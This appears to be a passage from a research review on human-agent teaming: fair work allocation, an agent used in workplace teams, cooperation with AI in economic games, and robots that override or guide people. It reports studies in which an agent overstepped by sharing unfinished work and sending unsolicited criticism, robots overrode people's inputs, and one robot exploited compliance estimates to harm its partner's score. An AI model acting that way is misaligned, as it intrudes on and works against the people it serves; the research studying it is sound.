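They had also expected fairer allocations to lower the team score, since the stronger player would get fewer turns. The scores did not differ significantly, and the median was higher when the minimum was higher. Weaker players scored less per turn in the 25% group, and Claure and colleagues suggest that these players may have stopped trying as hard. But UCB could produce a similar pattern even if players kept trying just as hard, because a player who starts badly gets fewer turns and so has less chance to bring their average back up.

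No group played without a minimum. In pilot games, no minimum produced much the same allocation as a 25% minimum, as in the 30-turn example above. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long tasks, where a minimum would matter most to the weaker player and could reduce the team's performance most.

The method also assumes that skill stays fixed, but players' scores rose over time in the 25% and 50% groups, mainly in the first half of the game. An agent that rarely gives a player a turn may not detect that the player has improved.

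### Tension between teammates

When an agent favours one person, the other may come to see that teammate as the rival. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment with a tower-building task and a later one with cooperative Tetris. It reports that unfair allocation by a machine could create tension between teammates, and that people who received more felt empowered over the others. Inequality aversion would instead predict that people who dislike being ahead would be uncomfortable with the extra share.

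In another experiment, a person and a robot competed at a version of the video game *Space Invaders* while a second robot gave one of them more help. People's judgements of fairness developed differently depending on when the unfair help came.

The effect of unfair allocation on team performance is less clear. Claure writes that it can affect performance, but Claure and colleagues had earlier written that the tower-building research found an effect on satisfaction and none on performance.

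### Who should schedule the work

Besides getting enough work, people care about which jobs they get and who decides. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) compared ways of sharing decision-making authority in manufacturing, looking for one that would make the team efficient and leave people willing to work with the robots. In an earlier conference version, Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that giving workers part of the authority over the schedule would achieve both, but an autonomous robot proved able to outperform a worker.

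Research from the same period suggests that an efficient schedule may not be enough. Claure and colleagues cite evidence that people can become less willing to work with a system that ignores their preferences. But Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* that people put efficiency first, and want a robot to consider their preferences only if the team doesn't lose too much by it.

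### Balancing ability and preference

Chang and colleagues tried to strike this balance in a virtual bakery, where a simulated robot assigned cookies to two people, who both worked throughout. One kind of cookie was quick to decorate because people could drag whole letters into place, while for the other they had to build each letter from small squares. The cookies also had themes people might love or hate, such as a local football team and its closest rival, so someone could be good at a job but dislike it.

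The first algorithm tried to equalise how far the two people could use their abilities and follow their preferences. Six people tried both this algorithm and one that considered only efficiency. Teams completed an average of 19.23 cookies with the fair algorithm and 24.55 with the efficient one. A simulation had predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the fair algorithm, but people gave it 3.33, not far above the efficient algorithm's 2.67. The most capable people wanted more of the work they did best, and equalising had taken some of it away.

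Chang and colleagues then devised a measure called fair-equity, based on a theory by the psychologist J. Stacy Adams. He proposed that people judge fairness by comparing what they get out of a job, relative to what they put in, with what somebody else gets. For two people, the measure is

F = Σ p₁ⱼT₁ⱼ / Σ c₁ⱼ − Σ p₂ⱼT₂ⱼ / Σ c₂ⱼ.

Here p₁ⱼ is how much person 1 likes job type j, T₁ⱼ is how many of those jobs they get, and c₁ⱼ is how good they are at them. The allocation is perfectly fair when F is zero.

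Suppose Ana and Ben have to share eight letter jobs and eight square jobs equally between them:

| | Ability: letters | Ability: squares | Liking: letters | Liking: squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The most efficient plan gives Ana all the letter jobs, because she has the bigger advantage at them. Her ratio is then about 0.67 (0.8/1.2), while Ben's is 2.4 (2.4/1.0). If each does four of each kind, Ana's ratio rises to 3.33 and Ben's to 4.4. Both get more work they like, and the gap between their ratios shrinks from 1.73 to 1.07, but the average ability applied to each job falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

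One weakness is that the measure counts ability as a contribution whether or not the person uses it, so a skilled person who made little effort would still have a claim to more of the pleasant work. Adams's own idea of a contribution included effort.

The new Fair-Efficient Algorithm gives efficiency a weight of 0.7 and fair-equity a weight of 0.3. Seven people compared it with the efficient robot. Each was better than their teammate at the letter jobs, but on average they much preferred the square jobs.

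| | Efficient robot | Fair-Efficient Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Fair in its use of abilities (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fair in its use of preferences (1–7) | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Fair overall (1–7) | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Three of the seven teams did about equally well with both robots. The researchers asked four people which robot they would choose next time, and two picked each one.

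Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they had so few participants. The clearest difference was in the rating for preferences, but the instructions had told participants which robot took preferences into account, which may have influenced their answers.

Nobody in the less capable role judged the new algorithm either, because that teammate was really a program, although participants believed they were working with somebody in the next room. In simulations of similar teams, the less capable member spent about 34% of their time on the work they did best with the new algorithm, and none with the efficient robot. It is still unknown whether a less capable person would consider this fair, or how to extend the measure to larger teams.

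### Agents that call on people as a resource

Language-model agents can now break a project into steps and decide which ones need a person. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent modelled on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use software tools such as databases. The agent treats the person as one more tool. It starts with a questionnaire about what the person can do, what they know and which decisions they want to keep. It then plans the work and asks them for things like creative ideas, preferences or permission.

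Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people. Half planned trips within a budget, and half wrote story outlines. Each person spent 15 minutes with the new agent and 15 minutes with a more conventional one that they had to direct themselves. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-4o.

- Accuracy in trip planning averaged 86.7% when the agent led and 72.7% when the person did.
- Stories received an average automatic score of 68.4 when the agent led, compared with 58.6. Independent raters also preferred them, with an average win rate of 61% against 37%.
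- Story writers reported less mental effort when the agent led, 70.6 compared with 87.9. Trip planners showed a similar tendency, but it was not significant.

Trip planners also found the leading agent less cold and distant, and one said it "felt like a partner", but some participants felt "carried along" by its strong guidance. Tang and colleagues report only their significant results, so it is hard to tell where the agent brought no benefit. The participants were 21 to 35 years old and most used AI frequently, so less experienced people might respond differently.

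The leading agent also followed guidelines for encouraging people, asking probing questions and using humour, so some of the benefit may have come from its communication style rather than from putting it in charge.

Each session in the study had only one participant, so nothing was shared out between people, and nobody could see the agent turn to a colleague more often than to them. Participants were planning a trip or story of their own, so they had little reason to want anything but a good result. An agent that called on several people would have to choose, as the Tetris program did, between relying on the most able of them and giving everyone a part.

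### An agent in more than 20 workplace teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent took part in team chats and shared documents, and could file bug reports, schedule meetings, summarise discussions and comment on people's behaviour without being asked.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They chose both supporters and critics, so the interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one was. Some of the paper's authors had developed the agent, but others did the interviews and analysis.

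People disagreed about the agent's role. One called it a "failing apprentice" and another a "talkative intern", while one team gave it a name and saw it as a teammate. Some disliked taking instructions from it, which one participant described as being "babysat". Others wanted it to challenge them. One appreciated being told that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and a manager thought an agent could usefully point out bad behaviour that nobody else dared to mention.

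The agent sometimes improved how teams divided their attention and sometimes made it worse. When two people dominated a chat channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that they move to a side thread. It also found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the author's technical lead then approved the document. But it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, and its comments on one team's documents "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

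It could also leave people with less help from their colleagues. One participant noticed that when the agent responded to a problem in the chat, everybody else assumed somebody was dealing with it. This discouraged them from helping, even though the agent had not taken anything the participant wanted.

Several participants found the agent intrusive. It shared a link to one person's unfinished poster before they were ready, and sent private messages criticising people's tone. One participant compared it to "big brother", and some moved sensitive conversations to places where it couldn't read them. Another, who felt the company had imposed the agent on the team, said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". People who felt involved in the decision to use it tended to be more patient with its mistakes. One compared it to a puppy with a lot of potential that they didn't trust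 yet.

Qadri and colleagues report no complaints that the agent took credit for anybody's work. In the closest case, the lost design document, the agent helped the author get recognition. They also don't report anyone calling the agent a rival. But one participant worried about the "dispensibility" of humans if agents gradually took over critical work. Another wanted people to keep making the decisions they were paid to make, and a manager wanted to reserve some responsibilities for people so they could advance in their careers. These concerns are about long-term competition for jobs rather than losing a particular task to the agent.

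Qadri and colleagues list the agent's role and its negative effects among their interview topics, but not competition. The agent also mostly handled routine coordination, such as bug reports and meetings. People might have had more reason to see it as a rival, or to compete with each other for its favour, if it had decided who got the most interesting projects.

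## How people treat agents as partners and as opponents

Most of the evidence on how people see agents comes from ratings and stated preferences, which cost people nothing to give. Economic games test what people do when treating an agent well costs them money. In these games, researchers can also change what people believe about an agent without changing how it plays, or change how it plays without changing what people believe about it.

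### The prisoner's dilemma with money at stake

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs. Each point was worth 8 pence, and the person's points come first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

As in the version described earlier, defecting always earns the person more in a single round. A person who defects is protecting themselves from earning nothing if they expect the partner to defect, but exploiting the partner for 7 extra points if they expect it to cooperate. Researchers need to know what the person expected to tell these motives apart.

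Repeating the game gives the person a reason to cooperate. In this experiment, each game had an 80% chance of continuing after any round, which means four more rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the person defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting gains the person 7 points now but costs them 13 in every later round, because they earn 17 instead of 30. The average loss is 52 points. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating pays whenever

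13·δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 7,

which is true when δ is at least 0.35.

### Earlier experiments with machines

Crandall and colleagues showed in 2018 that a machine could sustain cooperation with people in repeated games. According to Anwar and Georgalos, letting the machine send ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level seen between two human players.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paired people with a human or a bot in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told some people the truth about which kind of partner they had and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people learned that their partner was a bot (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*).

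The bots' cooperative play was evidently not enough. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason in nine experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation*. People expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Researchers call this lower cooperation the machine penalty. Yasseri and colleagues take such findings to mean that people can respond to a partner's actions without feeling obliged to return its favours.

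The penalty is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a follow-up by the same group, compared 600 people in Japan, who each played one of two games once, with 604 people who had played in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, but the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

### Exploiting an agent over several rounds

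*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Spain that used single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a repeated game of limited length. The artificial agent played on behalf of a human.

People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person in single rounds, but less likely to in the repeated game. The researchers also recorded what people expected their partner to do, and classed defecting while expecting cooperation as exploitation. People who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an agent than a human, so distrust of the agent cannot fully explain the lower cooperation.

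This is almost the opposite of the American result, where the penalty appeared in single rounds. Repeated rounds may let people learn that an agent keeps cooperating, which makes exploiting it feel safer. But they also let the agent retaliate, so more rounds wouldn't necessarily increase exploitation.

### What a conversation can change

Anwar and Georgalos asked whether talking to an AI partner would help. They recruited 234 people, most of whom played seven repeated games with the language model GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI. The model did not remember earlier games. Some people could not chat with it, some could chat before the first round of each game, and others could chat before every round.

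| | Person's rate of cooperation | Games in which cooperation broke down | Person defected first in those games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 49% | 64% | 99.6% |
| Chat before the first round | 84% | 27% | 81.5% |
| Chat before every round | 85% | 32% | 95.0% |

The model started by cooperating in at least about nine out of ten games, whether or not people could chat with it. Without a conversation, people still defected about half the time. One conversation removed most of this defection, and further conversations had almost no additional effect. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that there was little cooperation left to restore, because the model was predictable and usually followed the rule it had stated.

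Another group played with other people and could chat before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI before every round. This difference was only marginally significant and was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with a human, and most of the AI games took place at a different university. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that people always cooperate less with an AI partner, but only weak reason to think that they cooperate more.

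The study had no group in which two people played without chatting, so its results can't show whether the conversation removed a machine penalty or whether these participants would have treated an AI and a human alike anyway.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common with the AI was to always cooperate. These estimates are uncertain because most strategies look the same until somebody defects. When people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection.

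### A public goods game with one AI member

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) gave each of four players 100 tokens per round. Players chose how many to put into a shared account. The program multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so every player, including the contributor, received 0.375 tokens for each token contributed.

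| | Each contributor earns | Each player who gives nothing earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 150 | – |
| Three give everything | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| Nobody gives anything | – | 100 |

The group does best if everybody gives everything, but each player gains 0.625 tokens by keeping one.

Each group had three people and a bot, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution in the previous round. The groups played ten rounds, and after each one people saw the group's total but not who had given what.

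The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under both labels, with an estimated difference of 0.4 tokens. A statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction, though Mutzner and colleagues had not specified this test before the experiment. Nearly a fifth of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but leaving them out did not change the main result.

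The bot's strategy had no clear effect either. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, but they did not give significantly less when the bot gave nothing than when it gave everything. This makes it less surprising that they did not react to a label. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see what the AI contributes.

Afterwards, each person played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed had been in their group. The bot's label did not affect their willingness to cooperate. Participants who had played with an AI considered it part of the team, though they saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

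### Why some experiments find a gap

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Setting | Less cooperation with the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Pairs, one round | Yes |
| Follow-up in Japan | Pairs, one round | No |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Pairs, one round | No |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Pairs, limited number of rounds | Yes |
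| Anwar and Georgalos | Pairs, repeated rounds with chat | No |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Groups of four, only totals visible | No |

Group size could matter because defecting in a group can also hurt other people. When someone defects against an AI in a pair, only the AI loses points. In the public goods game, each token a person keeps leaves the bot and each of the two other people 0.375 tokens worse off, so a person cannot exploit the bot without also hurting them. Mutzner and colleagues similarly suggest that the presence of other people protects cooperation. They point to experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed that all their partners were machines, and a cooperation penalty did appear. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation in those experiments, but the gap closed only when they could also reward each other.

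The kind of feedback may also matter, because people who see only the group's total cannot reciprocate what the AI did or hold it responsible. Researchers could test this by running the same public goods game twice, once showing only totals and once showing each player's contribution.

Neither explanation is enough. Mutzner and colleagues also cite *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi and colleagues, 2025), in which 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI. Bazazi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, even though people played in pairs. Labels did matter to these participants, because the gender assigned to the partner affected cooperation.

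How people treat a machine may also depend on who receives its earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues found that the instructions in earlier experiments differed greatly on this point. In their own experiment, people returned a machine's favours much more when they knew its earnings would go to a human than when they knew nobody would benefit.

This result need not conflict with the Spanish experiment, where people exploited an agent acting for a human more than they exploited other people, because the two make different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues' result means that people treat a machine better when a human benefits. The Spanish result suggests that they may still not treat it as well as they would treat that human directly.

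### An auction that both players can lose

Research on competition with machines is rarer. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) studied 1,033 pairs in an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize.

The prize was 100 points. Either player could raise the highest bid by 5 at any time, even while ahead, but only the player who was behind could stop the round. If the final bids were 60 and 55, the winner earned 40 points and the loser lost 55.

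These rules make it hard to stop bidding. If one player has bid 100 and the other 95, the player who is behind loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice, so the bids can rise far beyond the value of the prize.

The auction is still a mixed-motive task. If the loser stops one step behind, the pair gains 5 points in total when the winning bid is 50 and loses points when it is higher. But if the two take turns winning with a single bid of 5, each can earn 1,425 points over the 30 rounds each pair played. Some human pairs did settle into this kind of truce at low bids.

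### Separating the label from the opponent

If people bid differently against an AI, they may be reacting to how it plays or to what they have heard about it. To separate these effects, Ferraz and Houf varied both the opponent and what people were told about it. People faced another person, an AI trained to imitate human bidders, or an AI trained to favour the human choices that had worked out best. Before the auction, they read a truthful description saying that they would face a human, one of the AIs, one of two equally likely opponents, or simply "an opponent".

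People who knew nothing about their opponent and faced a human had a median price of 56.2 points. The table shows how each change affected this price with the other factors held constant.

| Change | Effect on the median price |
|---|---|
| People read that they would or might face a human | +6.7 |
| People read that they would or might face an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 (not significant) |
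| People read that they would or might face "an AI" | −3.2 (not significant) |
| People read that they would or might face an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| People actually faced either AI | −9.3 |

The word "AI" had no clear effect unless the description also said that the machine was trained to play optimally. Ferraz and Houf suggest that expecting a human opponent may make people more competitive, while competing against an optimal machine may seem futile. An analysis they had not planned in advance is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead, but not how often they responded after falling behind.

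The descriptions had these effects even though many people apparently stopped believing them. After the auction, 61% of the people told they would face a human guessed that they had faced an AI, but they may have believed something different while bidding.

Despite the lower prices, both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to how they built the agents. Both AIs learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which had ended with positive earnings for both players, so they had few examples of a truce. The AIs also never stopped when they were only one step behind, so a person who bid 5 could not win by waiting for the AI to give up.

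The result is therefore about these two AIs rather than machines in general. The effects of the descriptions are more likely to apply elsewhere, but other differences between sessions may have contributed to them, since each combination of description and possible opponents had its own session and the sessions took place over several weeks. People also couldn't lose real money, which may have made high bids feel less risky.

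### What changes when the agent works for the team

In all these games, the agent has points of its own to win or lose. An agent that maximises the team total has no points of its own at stake, and it can play very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two players' points add up to 60 if both cooperate, 37 if only one does and 34 if neither does. The total is higher when the agent cooperates, whatever the person chooses, so an agent that maximises it one round at a time will always cooperate. The person can then earn 37 points a round instead of 30 by always defecting.

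An agent that looks further ahead might retaliate. If the person keeps defecting, one round of retaliation lowers the team total by 3 points, from 37 to 34. If retaliating leads the person to cooperate in the next round, the total then rises by 23 points. With one more round to play, retaliating is worthwhile if it raises the chance of cooperation by more than 3/23, or about 13 percentage points.

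In the auction, the team total is the prize minus both bids. A team optimiser would let the person win with their first bid of 5, because the total is 95 whoever wins. The AIs that Ferraz and Houf built did not do this, so the low share of pairs in which both gained is weak evidence about team optimisers.

It also matters whether anybody benefits from the agent's points. If nobody does, the team objective should leave those points out. The best plan in the prisoner's dilemma is then for the agent to cooperate and the person to defect, and calling this exploitation would be misleading. If the points stand for a colleague's time or a customer's order, the person's 7-point gain means somebody else loses 30.

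Paying the person half the team total removes the conflict over pay, as it does in the item example. They then get 30 points when both cooperate, 18.5 when only one does and 17 when neither does. The machine penalty is therefore most relevant to mixed-motive teams, such as a sales team whose members earn individual commission.

The effects of labels and beneficiaries don't depend on what the agent is trying to maximise, so they may carry over more readily. A person might give up a contested target sooner if they are told that the agent plays optimally. They might also be more willing to leave a target to the agent if they know which colleague will benefit. Neither idea has direct support yet, because the auction had no shared goal and von Schenk and colleagues studied how people divided money.

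### Whether constant yielding invites exploitation

People have one less reason to treat an agent well if it always gives way, because they lose nothing later by taking advantage of it now. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment on whether people respond this way. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. They knew whether each partner was a human or a machine.

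The machine partners were language-model agents with one of three personas. The cooperative agent tried to help the person, the selfish agent pursued only its own interest, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint one, with slightly more weight on its own. People cooperated with the fair agent about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish agent and the cooperative agent, even though the cooperative agent almost always cooperated.

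This is the clearest evidence here that constant generosity can fail to earn cooperation. However, partners changed every round, so no agent could retaliate against someone who had exploited it. The fair agent's success must have come from something other than the threat of punishment, perhaps from what it said.

When people could not chat with GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it usually retaliated after a defection, defecting for 2.4 rounds on average, but people still cooperated only 49% of the time. A single conversation did much more for cooperation than retaliation alone.

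In the public goods game, people did not give significantly less when playing with the bot that gave everything than when playing with the other bots. But they could not see that the generous contributions came from the bot.

The arena game suggests that an agent can yield more safely when the person has little to gain from abusing its deference. Omit always gave up a target the person had clicked on, and its teams scored about as well as any others. A person who claimed more targets than they could catch would only have lowered the team score. The risk of abuse is greater when people earn individual rewards or can save effort by leaving the hard work to the agent.

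## Insisting, yielding or guiding

When an agent's plan differs from a person's, the agent can insist on its own plan, yield to the person's, or guide the person towards its own. In the arena, the Omit agent always yielded, and the Ignorant agent disregarded what the person wanted. Other agents decide case by case, by estimating how the person is likely to respond.

### A model of how people adapt to a robot

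In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built such an estimate into a robot arm that clears two bottles from a table. A person steers the arm with a joystick, as someone with limited use of their arms might. Suppose they push the joystick towards the left bottle, but it is too heavy and the right one is the better choice. The joystick only sends requests to the robot, so the robot could ignore the person completely.

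The bounded-memory adaptation model describes the situation with three quantities:

- Each side has a mode, which is its current plan, such as heading for the left bottle.
- The history length k is the number of recent steps from which the person works out the robot's plan. Game theorists use a limited memory of this kind to model Simon's bounded rationality.
- The adaptability α is the probability that the person switches to the robot's plan when the two plans differ. With probability 1 − α, they keep their own.

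Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1, so the simulated person judges the robot only by its arm's last move. A move to the right suggests that the robot is going for the bottle on the right. A move straight ahead could lead to either bottle, so it gives the person little reason to switch.

The robot doesn't know α at the start and has to learn it from what the person does. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and the person refuses to switch. Somebody with an α of 0.75 refuses a quarter of the time, and somebody with an α of 0.25 refuses three-quarters of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that α is 0.75 falls from 0.5 to

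(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.25.

After a second refusal it falls to

(0.25 × 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.1.

The real robot considered five values of α between 0 and 1. It also had to estimate which bottle the person wanted, because people sometimes push a joystick the wrong way.

### When the robot stops insisting

When two partners carry a sofa, disagreement delays the work, so a robot trying to finish has a reason to give in to a stubborn person. Disagreement causes no delay in the joystick task, so Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for it. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.32 points for every step in which it seems to be following a different plan from the person's.

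A simplified calculation shows how this leads the robot to yield. Insisting for one more step costs 0.32 points and gains 1 point if the person then switches. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of a switch is greater than 0.32. With the two possible values of α above, the chances are:

| Refusals so far | Probability that α is 0.75 | Chance that the person switches next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
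| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The robot insists twice and yields after the second refusal. This assumes the robot can still change course without losing anything. If the arm is only three steps from the better bottle, ignoring the person the rest of the way loses 0.96 points and gains one. In simulations, the robot sometimes reached the better bottle for this reason even when α was 0. The simulated person had started by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognised that they were stubborn, the arm was nearly at the bottle.

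The size of the penalty determines how much the person's wishes count. With no penalty, the robot in the example would never yield, and with a penalty of 0.6 it would yield at once. The penalty represents the loss of trust that the designers expect from disagreement, and they have to choose its size.

The model also treats every refusal as a sign of low adaptability. The robot lowers its estimate of α by the same amount whether the person refused because they didn't notice its move, strongly prefer their own bottle, or have seen something wrong with the other one.

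### Three policies for the same robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot with 51 people, each of whom used it with one of three policies. Participants first chose which bottle they wanted the robot to take. The researchers then made the other bottle the better one, so that everyone started with a different plan from the robot's. Each person did the task three times and rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale.

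| Robot's policy | People | Bottle it reached | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better bottle | 18 | The better bottle every time | Significantly lower than with mutual adaptation |
| Always the person's bottle | 17 | The person's first choice in all three trials for 15 people | Highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | The better bottle for 9 people in the last trial, and for 12 at least once | 3.94 on average |

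The insisting robot scored 11 points every time. The mutually adapting robot averaged about 10.6 in the last trial, and the yielding robot could have averaged no more than about 10.1. All these differences in performance over the three trials were significant. Of the people who switched bottles while working with the adapting robot, only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behavior.

The result suggests that a robot can insist for a while without losing much trust, provided it gives way to people who hold firm. Each group had just 16 or 17 people, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust compared with the yielding robot. The robot that always insisted may also have had an unfair disadvantage. The researchers told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't report giving this group the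 same warning.

Participants also had little reason to care which bottle went first. Giving up a bottle is easier than giving up a 10-point target, so people in the arena might have held out longer or resented the robot more.

The main drawback of yielding is that the team can get stuck with a worse plan. Fifteen of the yielding robot's 17 users finished with the worse bottle every time, and nothing in the task could have shown them that the other was better. Mutual adaptation only reduces this problem, because the robot still settles for the worse plan once it concludes that a person won't switch. It treats α as fixed, so it has no reason to try again later, when the person may have learned more. People might also exploit an agent that always yields, as they exploited overly generous agents in some prisoner's dilemma experiments.

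### When the robot may be wrong

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot the correct answer in advance. A real agent may have misread the situation, in which case insisting on its plan makes the team worse off. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied teams in which either the person or the robot could be mistaken.

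A person steers a robot across a frozen lake on an 8-by-8 grid. Stepping on a slippery square drops the robot into a hole and sends it back to the start. Both partners can check only the neighbouring squares. The robot judges 75% of squares correctly everywhere, while the person judges 90% correctly in clear air but only 40% in fog. The person can also use a perfectly accurate sensor for a small penalty.

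The team scores 80 points, minus one for each step, ten for each fall and two for each use of the sensor, plus 30 if it reaches the goal. A team that takes 20 steps, falls once, uses the sensor twice and reaches the goal scores 80 − 20 − 10 − 4 + 30 = 76.

Whether the robot should insist depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose the robot and the person disagree about whether a square is slippery, and their errors are independent. In clear air, the chance that the person is right and the robot wrong is 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075. The person is right in three out of four such disagreements, so the robot should usually yield. In fog, these chances are 0.1 and 0.45, so the person is right in only about 18% of disagreements.

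Natarajan and colleagues first compared five versions of a robot, and twenty-nine people tried all of them. In one version, the robot never intervened. In the other four, it either blocked the person's move or replaced it with its own, with or without an explanation. The robot followed a fixed rule for when to step in, and gave way if the person kept choosing the same move.

Teams scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it did nothing. But most people ranked the robot that took control without explaining last as a partner, even below the one that never helped. As in the arena, people disliked a partner that raised the team's score by overriding what they were doing.

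### Estimating compliance

For a second experiment, Natarajan and colleagues built a robot that estimates how likely a person is to comply with it. Each time the robot intervenes, it updates this estimate based on whether the person complies. For example, if it starts with one assumed acceptance and one assumed refusal, its estimate is 1/2. After three real acceptances and one real refusal, the estimate is 4/6. The robot then simulates many possible continuations of the game, including the person's predicted responses, and chooses whether to leave the person's move alone, block it or take over.

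Unlike α, this estimate can track changes in a person's willingness to comply during the task. In the analysis of 25 new participants, teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with the fixed rule. Participants also trusted and liked it more. Seventeen ranked it first, five preferred the fixed rule and three didn't answer. The researchers consider the sample too small to compare the rankings reliably, and each person played only two rounds with each robot.

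The experiment included a third robot that used the same method to lower the team's score. It pushed the average score below zero, and 22 of the 25 people ranked it last. A robot that estimates when somebody will comply can therefore use that estimate for any objective, including one that harms that person.

When a person refuses to step on a square, the helpful robot updates only its estimate of the person's compliance, not its view of the ice. The calculation above suggests that it should update both, at least in clear air, because a refusal by someone with good eyesight is also evidence about the square.

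### Whether explaining the plan helps

Explanations made the robot on the lake more popular, and most people's favourite was the one that blocked a move and explained why. But adding an explanation did not significantly raise the team's score for either way of intervening.

Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the game was too simple for explanations to make a difference. They also call their comparison of scores underpowered, so explanations may have had a modest benefit. Showing people the reasons did increase compliance in the drone experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe. Both findings can hold, because complying more often raises the score only if the agent's advice is better than what the person would have done.

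Neither experiment shows whether an explanation makes an agent seem less like a competitor. Nikolaidis and colleagues could have tested this with a fourth robot that told people why the other bottle was better. People who switched would then have known what they gained, and continued refusal would have been clearer evidence that someone preferred their own choice.

### Guiding people by moving

An agent can also reveal its plan through its actions and leave the person to draw the conclusion. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent*, tested this with a chase through a maze. A person and an agent must trap one of two fleeing targets by approaching it from both sides. One target is the better choice, but people have trouble telling which. For example, a target in a short passage may look easy to catch but have time to escape down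 a side path. Neither player can turn back, so they must agree on a target early.

The researchers compared three agents:

- The supportive agent assumes that the person won't change targets. It works out which one they want and helps them chase it.
- The explicit guidance agent tells the person which target is best and expects them to go for it.
- The implicit guidance agent chooses moves from which the person can work out its target, and expects them to join in.

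The implicit agent uses the same backward reasoning that people use to infer a goal from an action. It can leave its starting point by three routes. The central one is the shortest way to both targets, so taking it doesn't show which target the agent is heading for. A detour upwards makes sense mainly for an agent heading for the upper target. Suppose an agent would take this detour with probability 0.6 when heading for the upper target and 0.1 when heading for the lower one. A person who initially thought both targets equally likely would, after seeing the detour, be about 86% sure that the agent was heading for the upper one.

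The detour adds a few steps for the team. The agent's objective subtracts 1 point for each step and adds 100 for catching the person's target, so an extra step is worth taking if it raises the chance of a catch by more than about one percentage point.

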